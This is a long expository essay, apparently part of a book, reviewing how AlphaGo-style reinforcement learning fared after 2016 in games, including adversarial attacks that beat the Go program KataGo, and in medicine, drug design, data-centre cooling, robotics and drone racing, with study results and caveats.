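One likely reason TD-Gammon's method did not carry over to chess is that backgammon's dice lead a program into many different positions, whereas a chess program that always plays the moves it rates highest can keep repeating the same kinds of game. AlphaZero succeeded at chess, shogi and Go about 25 years later, with much faster computers and tree search as part of its training. TD-Gammon was therefore a step towards a more general method, but nobody could have predicted from its success how long the next step would take.

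Tests of trained programs often used the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained programs on the standard game and tested them on variations without further training. One variation added a wall in the middle, another moved the paddle, and a third made the player keep several balls in play. People have no trouble with such changes. The team's own program, which learned rules of cause and effect about objects, handled them better than a standard deep reinforcement learning program.

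This comparison needs some caution, since Kansky and colleagues all worked for Vicarious, the company that developed the winning program. Their design also relied on a separate vision system to identify the objects, so learning the game did not include learning to see. But another team found the same weakness in standard programs. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, changed only the appearance of Breakout. Their program scored 302 points on the normal screen after 43 million frames of training:

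| Change to the screen | Score with no further training | Score after converting the images back |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangle the size of a brick | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves occasionally | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines in the background | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left | 0 | 338 |

Retraining the program on the changed screen took at least as long as training a new one. With the rectangle, new programs consistently scored over 300, while retrained ones struggled to pass 200 in the same time. For the last column, Gamrian and Goldberg trained a second network to convert each changed image into one that looked like the original game. The Breakout program then played as well as before, so it still had the skill but could use it only on images like those it was trained on.

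Training on more varied material reduces this problem. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tested programs on CoinRun, a running and jumping game that can generate endless new levels. Programs trained on a small set of levels did much worse on unseen ones. The difference shrank as the researchers added training levels, though programs could still overfit even when trained on thousands of levels.

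Go programs have also become more flexible. KataGo, a free program that learns by self-play on volunteers' computers, uses the same network for many board sizes and several versions of the rules. The inability to adapt that Brooks described is therefore not inherent to self-play, but developers have to anticipate a change before they can train a program to handle it.

### Strange strategies that beat Go programs

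KataGo was far stronger than any human player when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a way to beat it almost every time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's mistakes. The opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than copies of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

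Wang and colleagues' first opponent won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, but it won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass while the opponent was ahead under the computer scoring rules. They then prevented KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result, and this opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained a new opponent against the corrected program and found a much more serious weakness. The opponent lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. The opponent won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against the original program searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans.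 The opponent still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer.

The opponent was a poor player that even amateurs could beat. Its training had used about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's, all of it for learning to beat one program. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned its trick by studying the games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players later beat several other leading Go programs in the same way.

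The likely explanation is that such rings seldom appear in self-play. A program becomes very good at the positions that it and its copies often reach, but may play poorly in simple positions that they rarely reach. The dice in backgammon had helped TD-Gammon with this problem.

KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo, even when that version searched only 32 positions a move. But after more training, the opponent won 47 per cent of games against the same version, even though KataGo was now searching 4,096 positions a move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of repair more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

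The first defence was KataGo's own, which by then had been running for over a year. A new attacker beat the strongest KataGo network of December 2023 in 65 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. The developers added examples of the attacker's play to the training, but another attacker won 56 per cent of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. KataGo would give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented it from taking them back. The attacker that exploited this won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but did less well when it searched more.

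For the second repair, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other through nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. They also trained a new attacker with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the repaired program. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the repair had made it much harder for an attacker trained with little computing to beat KataGo when it searched deeply.

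The third repair replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently. The new program reached the level of top human players, but an attacker adapted to it won 78 per cent of games. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the type of network was not the cause of the weakness and that self-play training probably was.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions that training to correct particular blind spots was still going on through 2025. In August 2026, the main project began using transformers for its practice games because they are stronger and more efficient. By then it had far more training games than AlphaGo Zero played. The result for Tseng's transformer is a reason to doubt that switching to transformers will remove the weakness by itself.

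KataGo is still a strong player and beats people who play normally. Programs in hospitals and warehouses also face unfamiliar situations, such as unusual patients and damaged boxes, even though no opponent is trying to create them. A program's average results can hide serious errors in these rare cases, and the consequences can be worse than losing a game of Go.

### Games without known rules or a full view

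Supporters of the game methods could reply that later programs succeeded without some of Go's advantages. In Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, players cannot see most of what their opponents do, and a match requires thousands of decisions. OpenAI started in 2017 with a reduced version, with one player on each side, both using the same character. Its later program, OpenAI Five, learned the team game by playing against itself and beat the world champions in April 2019.

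In the same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II, where players also have to act without seeing the whole map. It first learned by imitating recorded human games, then practised against a large group of earlier and rival versions of itself. Some of these were trained to find weaknesses in the main versions, an approach that Wang and colleagues thought might help protect Go programs too.

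Neither program searched ahead as AlphaGo did, so neither had to compute the result of each possible action before choosing one. They still needed a great deal of practice in the game software. According to Kurenkov's 2018 essay in The Gradient, OpenAI's Dota program used 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores to gain thousands of years of playing experience. He also pointed out that the program received information directly from the game, so it did not have to interpret a screen or move a mouse. A robot has no such connection to the objects around it.

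DeepMind's MuZero, which appeared in 2019, replaced the exact rules that AlphaZero had used in its search with a model it learned itself. The model predicted only the quantities used in the search: the reward, the likely good moves and the chance of success. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on the 57 Atari games. This was a substantial advance because a program that can learn how its surroundings behave might plan in places where nobody has written down the rules.

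But MuZero had to learn its model from experience, which came from games that ran quickly and had exact scores. It no longer needed the rules to look ahead, but the game software still applied them during practice. On a hospital ward, it would have to learn how patients respond by observing real patients, and it could not safely use trial and error on them.

| What Go provides | OpenAI Five and AlphaStar | MuZero |
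|---|---|---|
| Known rules for looking ahead | Not needed, because they did not search | Replaced by a learned model |
| A full view of the situation | No longer needed | Still available in board games, and nearly so in most Atari games |
| A limited set of actions | Far more choices, but within the game's commands | Still needed |
| An exact final score | Still needed | Still needed |
| Cheap, almost unlimited practice | Still needed | Still needed |

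MuZero's first commercial use also had the last two features in the table. DeepMind adapted it to compress YouTube videos by deciding how much detail to keep in each frame, and reported a small saving in data at the same picture quality. The compression software could try any choice immediately and measure the resulting size and quality, and a bad choice during training did no harm. A robot arm can practise only slowly. On a hospital ward, a system can't practise safely, and there is no score that everyone accepts.

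## Hospitals, drugs and energy after AlphaGo

DeepMind set up DeepMind Health in February 2016, two weeks before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Its first product was Streams, a phone app that warned hospital staff when blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Byford told Hassabis that the app did not seem to use much AI. Hassabis did not disagree. He called NHS software "pretty terrible" and said DeepMind was supplying its own for free.

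Streams used an existing NHS formula that compares the creatinine (a waste product) in a patient's blood with earlier results. The app sent warnings straight to a specialist's phone. A 2019 evaluation at the Royal Free Hospital in London found that staff missed 3.3 per cent of cases, down from 12.4 per cent, but that patients' kidneys were no more likely to recover. The hospital had also given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, and in 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that this had broken the law. Google later took over the app and in 2021 announced plans to close it.

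### Eye scans and kidney warnings

DeepMind's medical research, which Hassabis and colleagues listed separately from the hospital apps, did use machine learning. At Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the team worked with three-dimensional scans of the layers of the retina. Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues described the result in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (2018). One network, trained on 877 scans marked by hand, turned each scan into a map of tissues and signs of disease. A second network, trained on 14,884 scans with known diagnoses, used the map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist.

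On scans from 997 other patients, the system recommended the wrong urgency in 5.5 per cent of cases. The best two of eight human experts were wrong in 6.7 and 6.8 per cent when they saw only the scans, but the experts improved when they also had the patients' notes and photographs of the eye. On scans from a different make of machine, the system's error rate rose to 46.6 per cent, much as a change to the screen had made the Breakout programs fail. Retraining the first network with 152 scans from that make of machine reduced the rate to 3.4 per cent.

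In the kidney study, published a year later, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It predicted, up to 48 hours ahead, 55.8 per cent of in-hospital episodes of acute kidney injury and 90.2 per cent of those that led to dialysis. It raised two false alarms for every correct one. Only about 6 per cent of the patients were women. The team tested the network on past records, so nobody knew whether its warnings would have helped.

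Both projects used supervised learning. The eye scans came with diagnoses, and the kidney records showed which patients later fell ill. Neither system learned through self-play or searched through possible treatments. Their training most resembled the first stage of AlphaGo's, when the policy network learned from human games, but researchers had been using supervised learning to train image-recognition networks for years before AlphaGo.

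### The AI Clinician

Treating a patient over several days resembles playing Go, because each decision affects the choices that follow. This is especially true of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids given through a vein and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to use. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) applied reinforcement learning to hospital records to look for the best doses.

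They built the system, which they called the AI Clinician, from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at one American hospital:

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, with 48 measurements and other facts for each block, such as blood pressure and age.
2. They grouped similar blocks into 750 states, so that each state stood for patients in roughly the same condition.
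3. They sorted treatments into 25 combinations, from five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor.
4. They used the records to estimate how likely each combination was to move a patient from one state to another, or to end in survival or death.
5. They set a reward of 100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying, and calculated which treatment gave the highest expected reward in each state.

Suppose that survival is worth 100 and death −100, and that in one state treatment A leads directly to survival 80 per cent of the time and to death 20 per cent. Its value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Treatment B leads equally often to a state worth 90 and a state worth 10, so its value is 50, and the program recommends A. The value of each state depends on the best treatment available there, so the program repeats the calculation until the recommendations stop changing.

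Komorowski and colleagues could not safely let the AI Clinician try out doses on patients, so they had to judge it from the treatments doctors had already given. Their method gave most weight to patients whose doctors happened to choose the treatments the program would have chosen. On 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals, the estimated value was 84.5 for the program's treatments and 56.9 for the doctors'.

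This estimate rests on fewer patients than the full 79,073. The average stay in the records lasted about 14 blocks. If doctors followed the program's advice half the time, at random, only one patient in about 16,000, or about five in total, would receive treatment that matched it in all 14 blocks.

Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to those the program recommended. But doctors often give unusually large doses because a patient is already getting worse. Patients whose treatment differed most from the program's advice may therefore have been more likely to die whatever dose they received.

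*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter et al., 2019) challenged the results. In the paper's own version of the system, giving no fluids or vasopressors usually scored better than the doctors' treatments. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) replied that this comparison counted only the healthiest patients, since the others had all received treatment. According to the reply, the AI Clinician was different because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors had given. This explains the result, but it also confirms that the scoring method can make a policy look good by changing which patients count.

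The two groups also disagreed about how quickly to adjust treatment. Jeter et al. suggested acting quickly when blood pressure fell, while the AI Clinician worked in four-hour blocks. Komorowski and colleagues admitted that four hours was "quite coarse", but argued that short-term correction of blood pressure does not always help patients survive. They also objected, fairly, to the critics' test, which used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

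To show that the program avoided eccentric advice, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of doctors had chosen the treatment it recommended. The recommended treatment was rarer in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total. The researchers agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" to use as a medical device.

In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) still described a "severe evaluation challenge" for reinforcement learning in sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how the AI Clinician's advice changed doctors' prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios, not in actual treatment.

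### What doctors and patients use

AI first entered ordinary medical practice through programs that analyse medical images. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Authorisation does not require proof that patients live longer or recover sooner, and most of these devices have no such evidence.

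The best evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. In Sweden, Kristina Lång of Lund University led the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening. Two radiologists normally read every breast X-ray. With AI support, a program scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the high-risk X-rays. Lång's team reported in 2025 that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening. The number of readings fell by 44 per cent, and false alarms hardly increased.

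Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial's main test was how many women developed cancer after a clear result and before their next screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to results published in The Lancet in January 2026. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse, and saving radiologists' time is a clear benefit. The trial was too short to show whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

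Language models, which learn to predict text, then spread through medicine much faster. In January 2026 OpenAI said more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. Doctors often use language models to write notes. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI programs that draft notes from a recording of the appointment, or to neither. One program cut the time doctors spent on each note by about 10 per cent compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference.

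In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that checked clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The clinic company Penda Health built it with OpenAI's language model. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The groups also differed in how many patients later said they felt no better, but that difference could have been due to chance. The reviewers worked from written notes, which the tool could have improved without improving the care.

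Patients who consult a language model alone may not get the right answer even when the model can give it. In a trial published in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 people in Britain to read descriptions of medical problems, identify the cause and decide what to do. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used their usual methods. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than the control group. People using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several in the reply. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it was not the main cause of these failures.

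### Practice consultations for AMIE

Google used a form of self-play to train a language model to ask patients better questions. Tao Tu and colleagues described the model, AMIE, in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025). Transcripts of real consultations were poor training material because they contain interruptions and unclear speech and cover only some illnesses, so Google generated thousands of artificial consultations. A language model played a patient with an assigned illness, AMIE played the doctor, and a third model criticised the doctor's questions and advice. AMIE then repeated the consultation using the criticism. Google trained AMIE on the improved conversations and used the new version to produce the next set.

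AlphaGo Zero had also used its own practice to make better training examples, so the idea carried over. But the rules of Go determine who won, whereas a language model judged these consultations, and it could make the same mistakes as AMIE and so approve them. Google still trained AMIE by supervised learning, partly on examples from real consultations and medical examinations, and AMIE did not use tree search.

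To test AMIE, Google hired actors to play patients in 159 scenarios. Each actor held text conversations with AMIE and with one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which was which. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including the accuracy of its diagnoses, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. This is good evidence that the training made AMIE good at consulting by text, though the format put the doctors at a disadvantage because they normally see and examine their patients. The study could not measure whether anyone's health improved, since the actors were not ill.

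### Drugs designed with AI

Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with methods that build on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Hassabis, who also headed the new company, discussed its progress in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). In February it had about 17 drug programmes. Some cancer drugs were in early, preclinical tests, and Hassabis hoped to start moving towards trials in people by the end of the year if the tests succeeded.

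Hassabis explained that a protein's shape is only a small part of what a drug designer needs. Isomorphic is also building systems to predict where a compound will attach to a protein and what it will do there. These systems learn mainly from measured examples, without self-play. He said that searching for compounds by computer was hundreds or thousands of times more efficient than searching in a laboratory. He acknowledged that drugs would still need trials in people, and put a drug's overall chance of success at about 10 per cent.

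Insilico Medicine, a company founded in 2014, has got further with rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. One AI system helped choose the protein to target, and another proposed molecules that might block it. The second system combines many networks that generate molecules, and uses reinforcement learning to favour molecules that score highly for properties such as binding and safety. AlphaGo also used reinforcement learning, but the rules of Go determine who has won a game, whereas the scores for a molecule are only predictions.

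The first sign that rentosertib might work came from a trial of 71 patients in China, published in Nature Medicine in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Only 18 patients received that dose, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval.

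Zasocitinib, a treatment for the skin disease psoriasis, reached that stage earlier. Scientists at Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger designed it using physical simulations that calculate how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The Japanese company Takeda bought the drug and reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. These simulations are closer to what IBM had in mind in 1997 than to anything in AlphaGo.

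A 2024 analysis by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues compared AI-discovered drugs with the industry's past record. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the historical average. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent passed, similar to the average. The sample was small, but the results suggest that AI had become better at designing molecules with suitable properties than at choosing which biological process to target.

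### Cooling Google's data centres

DeepMind's first large industrial result came four months after the match with Lee. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that learned from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres. One group of neural networks predicted how efficiently the building would use energy under different settings. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid unsafe settings. Staff carried out the system's recommendations. Evans and Gao published a graph of one typical test day, on which energy use dropped when the system was on and rose again when it was off.

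The headline figure of 40 per cent referred only to the energy used for cooling. Evans and Gao also reported a 15 per cent reduction in overhead, meaning the energy a building uses beyond what its computers use. If the overhead is 12 units for every 100 that the computers use, about Google's average at the time, cutting it by 15 per cent saves 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6 per cent of the total. Yet Hassabis and colleagues described the same result as a 15 per cent improvement in "the buildings' energy efficiency".

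Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported that a new version of the AI system was operating the cooling equipment itself. Every five minutes it chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. Over nine months, its improvement on past performance grew from 12 to about 30 per cent, which they attributed to the growing supply of data. They had also kept the system within a narrower range of settings than before, which limited the possible savings.

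The most detailed evidence comes from outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month tests of a similar system at two sites, carried out with the cooling company Trane. The AI and Trane's usual controller ran the equipment on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling, and ignored the first two hours after each change of controller. The AI used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's controller at a university and 13 per cent less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

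These savings are less than a third of the 40 per cent that DeepMind announced in 2016, but the buildings were different. A data centre needs fairly steady cooling, while demand in a commercial building changes as people come and go. Trane had also improved its own controller before the trials, so the AI might save more in a typical building. It saved least in hot weather and when demand was high, because the equipment was then running close to full power and there was little left to adjust.

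Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and received only about 300 new examples a day from each site. Past records were of limited help because the usual controller had kept many settings constant. Networks trained on these records often predicted energy use from the weather and other conditions without using the settings, so they were useless for choosing new settings. The researchers had to add tests based on engineers' knowledge and train mainly on data from periods when the AI was in control.

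Whether the earlier Google system used reinforcement learning depends partly on the definition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes the two building trials but leaves out the data centres because no public technical account settles the question. Luo and colleagues say the central algorithms were similar in both. In the building trials, the AI sampled 100,000 possible combinations of settings, discarded those likely to break a limit and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It retrained every day on the results. The system resembled AlphaGo in predicting the value of actions and learning from experience, but it had no opponent to practise against and did not search through sequences of future moves.

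### The talks with National Grid

In March 2017 DeepMind was talking to National Grid, which then balanced Britain's electricity supply and demand. Environment+Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI* (2017) quoted Hassabis saying it would be "amazing" to cut the country's energy use by 10 per cent through optimisation alone. Current News' *National Grid in talks to use AI* reported that National Grid had confirmed the talks and that DeepMind wanted to predict peaks in supply and demand, which would help the grid use more renewable power.

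Better predictions could reduce waste, but this work was never likely to save 10 per cent of the energy Britain uses. Electricity provides only about a fifth of that energy, so saving a tenth of the total through the grid would mean cutting electricity use by half. Both sides confirmed in March 2019 that the talks had ended without an agreement.

DeepMind had meanwhile worked on forecasting for Google's own wind farms. A February 2019 headline in Fortune said DeepMind could predict their output 36 hours ahead. The British grid operator found other partners, and National Grid ESO's *Former DeepMind expert’s AI tool* announced a project to forecast solar power with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit company co-founded by a former DeepMind researcher. The operator later adopted AI solar forecasting, and The Energyst's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting* put the expected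 saving at £30 million a year.

Alphabet returned to the British grid through a different part of the company, its Tapestry project. Latief (2025) reported in *UK’s NESO partners with Alphabet’s Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project* that Tapestry would help NESO, as the grid operator is now called, decide which power stations, wind farms and batteries to call on. NESO says the work could reduce costs. In September 2026, the UK government's *Vision for an AI enabled clean energy system* (2026) still described what AI "could" do for the energy system.

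### Verdicts on the health and energy forecasts

Hassabis was right that AI would diagnose conditions from medical images, though the programs that do so learned from labelled examples. His forecast about vital signs came partly true. Smartwatches can warn of an irregular heartbeat, but they do it by recognising patterns in the pulse, not by the reinforcement learning he had expected to suit this work. Cooling came closest to using AlphaGo's methods. Jim Gao has since co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control systems for industrial cooling. But the published savings are too small and too few to be the large change DeepMind hoped for, and Google's data centres used 27 per cent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023.

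| Forecast | Verdict in December 2026 | Main methods so far |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from medical images | Arrived by another route | Supervised learning |
| Complex disease analysis | Arrived in part | Supervised learning and language models |
| Tracking of vital signs and healthier lifestyles | Arrived in part | Pattern recognition |
| Drug discovery | Arrived in part | Generative networks, reinforcement learning and physical simulation |
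| New cures for diseases | Not arrived | Drug candidates still in trials |
| Cooling methods extended to other industrial systems | Arrived in part | Learned predictions and reinforcement learning |
| Dramatically lower energy consumption | Not arrived | Savings at individual sites |
| A 10 per cent saving in Britain's energy use | Not arrived | Forecasting of solar power |

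## Robots after AlphaGo

In his 2016 interview with Byford, Hassabis said that industrial robots were already physically capable but lacked intelligence, which he expected they would gain through learning. In the same month, Google researchers published an unusually large test of robots that learned by practice.

### Learning to grasp with real arms

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had robot arms try to pick household and office objects out of a bin with a two-fingered gripper. They ran between 6 and 14 arms for two months and collected about 800,000 attempts. The arms began with random movements, which picked something up 10 to 30 per cent of the time. The robots recorded the results automatically, mainly by photographing the bin before and after dropping whatever they held.

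A neural network learned from these records to estimate the chance that a given movement would end in a successful grasp. The system chose each movement by scoring 64 random candidates, keeping the best six, generating 64 more like them and repeating the process. It made a new choice two to five times a second, so it could correct itself if an object rolled. On objects it had never seen, it failed in 20 of 100 attempts, compared with 35 for a system that engineers had designed by hand.

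This was supervised learning, and the network considered only the next grasp. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) switched to reinforcement learning, a few months after Alex Irpan had published his warning about the method's limits. The new network estimated how likely each small movement was to lead eventually to a lifted object. Training adjusted each estimate towards the estimate for the best movement that could follow, so credit for a successful lift spread back to the movements that had prepared for it. The arms learned to knock over a ketchup bottle because it was easier to pick up lying down.

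Over four months, seven robots made 580,000 attempts to pick up objects. After training on these attempts alone, the system picked up new objects 87 per cent of the time. Another 28,000 attempts with the latest version of the program raised this to 96 per cent. The 2016 method managed 78 per cent in the same test. When a robot had to empty a bin, the new system's success rate fell to 76 per cent over 30 attempts, because the last few objects were small and often stuck in a corner.

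Reinforcement learning worked on real robots, but here one skill took four months of practice. Random movements would rarely have earned a reward, so the researchers wrote a simple grasping routine to start the training and used it until the learned program succeeded half the time.

Walking is even harder to practise on a real machine. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues explain in *How to train your robot with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) that learning to walk often takes tens of millions of samples, which could mean months of data collection, and that repeated falls quickly damage the robot.

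### Practice in varied simulations

A simulated robot can fall over as often as necessary, and thousands of copies can practise at once. But a program trained in simulation often fails on the real machine. For example, it may have learned to rely on an exact amount of friction, and then drop an object that is slightly more slippery. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and the real world the reality gap.

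One remedy is to train the program in many different simulations instead of a single accurate one. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects in hundreds of thousands of crude computer images with random colours, patterns, lighting and camera positions. They reasoned that, with enough variety, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". Although its training included no photographs of the real objects, the network located them to within about 1.5 centimetres.

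In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the simulated physics between practice sessions. A program trained with different amounts of friction cannot rely on any one value, so it has to respond to how the object actually moves. Their robot arm learned entirely in simulation to push an object to a target, and it did this about as well in reality.

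### The hand and the Rubik's cube

OpenAI tried the same approach on a much harder task, solving a Rubik's cube with one robot hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team used the training system that had produced OpenAI Five, the company's Dota 2 program. An ordinary solving program worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube.

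Earlier researchers had chosen by hand how much to vary each simulation. OpenAI automated the choice:

1. Training began with a single simulation, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. The system picked one property, such as the size of the cube, and set it to the edge of its current range.
3. It measured how well the network performed there.
4. If the network did well, the system widened the range. If it did badly, the system narrowed it.

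By the end, the width of the simulated cube varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity from about 60 to 140 per cent of its real strength. The network also had a memory, so it could adjust to the particular cube it was holding. In simulated tests, it eventually needed about four seconds to turn the whole cube over, 1.6 seconds less than on its first try.

Training took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The researchers then gave the real hand ten trials with a cube whose built-in sensors measured the angle of each face. The hand completed 15 face turns in six trials and the full sequence of 26 in two. Almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 turns, so the full sequence was close to the worst case. When the system had to judge the angles from cameras alone, the hand completed 15 turns in two trials and 26 in none.

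These results support the idea of training in varied simulations, since the network had never practised on a real hand. They also show how much practice even one object could require. The hand still often dropped the cube, and the skill it had learned could not be used for washing dishes.

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research, according to a company statement in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. The company said other approaches, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, were producing faster progress. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, gave a more specific reason on the Weights & Biases podcast *What could make AI conscious?*. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data that the robots generated themselves. Zaremba had since concluded that training a network first on a large body of existing data,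 as OpenAI did with text, was about 100 times cheaper, and robotics had no such data.

Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and said a robotics company would probably have continued with it. He thought the field might advance with either a natural way to collect a great deal of robot data or powerful models trained on video. He was less hopeful about simulated humanoids, which had been walking for years although "none of it works in reality".

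### Walking and racing

Researchers were already training four-legged robots in simulation and then running them in the real world. Ibarz and colleagues trained a small one called Minitaur for two to three hours in simulation, with a simple reward for walking fast and efficiently. Once they had dealt with the differences between simulation and reality, the real robot could walk after few or no practice runs. It was more agile and used less energy than with controllers designed by traditional methods. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that a larger robot trained in simulation had finished a hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

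The clearest contest with people came in drone racing. Pilots wear headsets that show the view from their drone's camera and fly through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour. In June 2022 an autonomous drone called Swift raced three human champions in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich, where most of its designers worked. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, give the results:

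| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of the MultiGP world cup | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, in 17.47 seconds, about half a second faster than the best human time. It lost ten races, eight because it hit a gate or the other drone and two because it was slower.

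At each step of training, Swift received a reward made up of four parts:

reward = progress towards the next gate + keeping that gate in view + smooth control − penalty for crashing

One hundred simulated drones practised at once, in flights of up to 1,500 steps, or about 15 seconds. Training covered roughly 12 days of simulated flight and took 50 minutes on one workstation. Kaufmann and colleagues then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds and measured how its movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulation. They added those differences to the simulator, rather than varying the physics at random, and trained for a little longer.

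Swift's training resembled AlphaGo's more than anything in the hospital projects did, but it involved neither self-play nor tree search. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it could not slow down to protect a lead, as the human pilots did. It also depended on conditions like those in training, and a change in lighting could make it fail. It had not learned to recover from a crash. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, also steered by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning, beat human champions at a tournament in Abu Dhabi.

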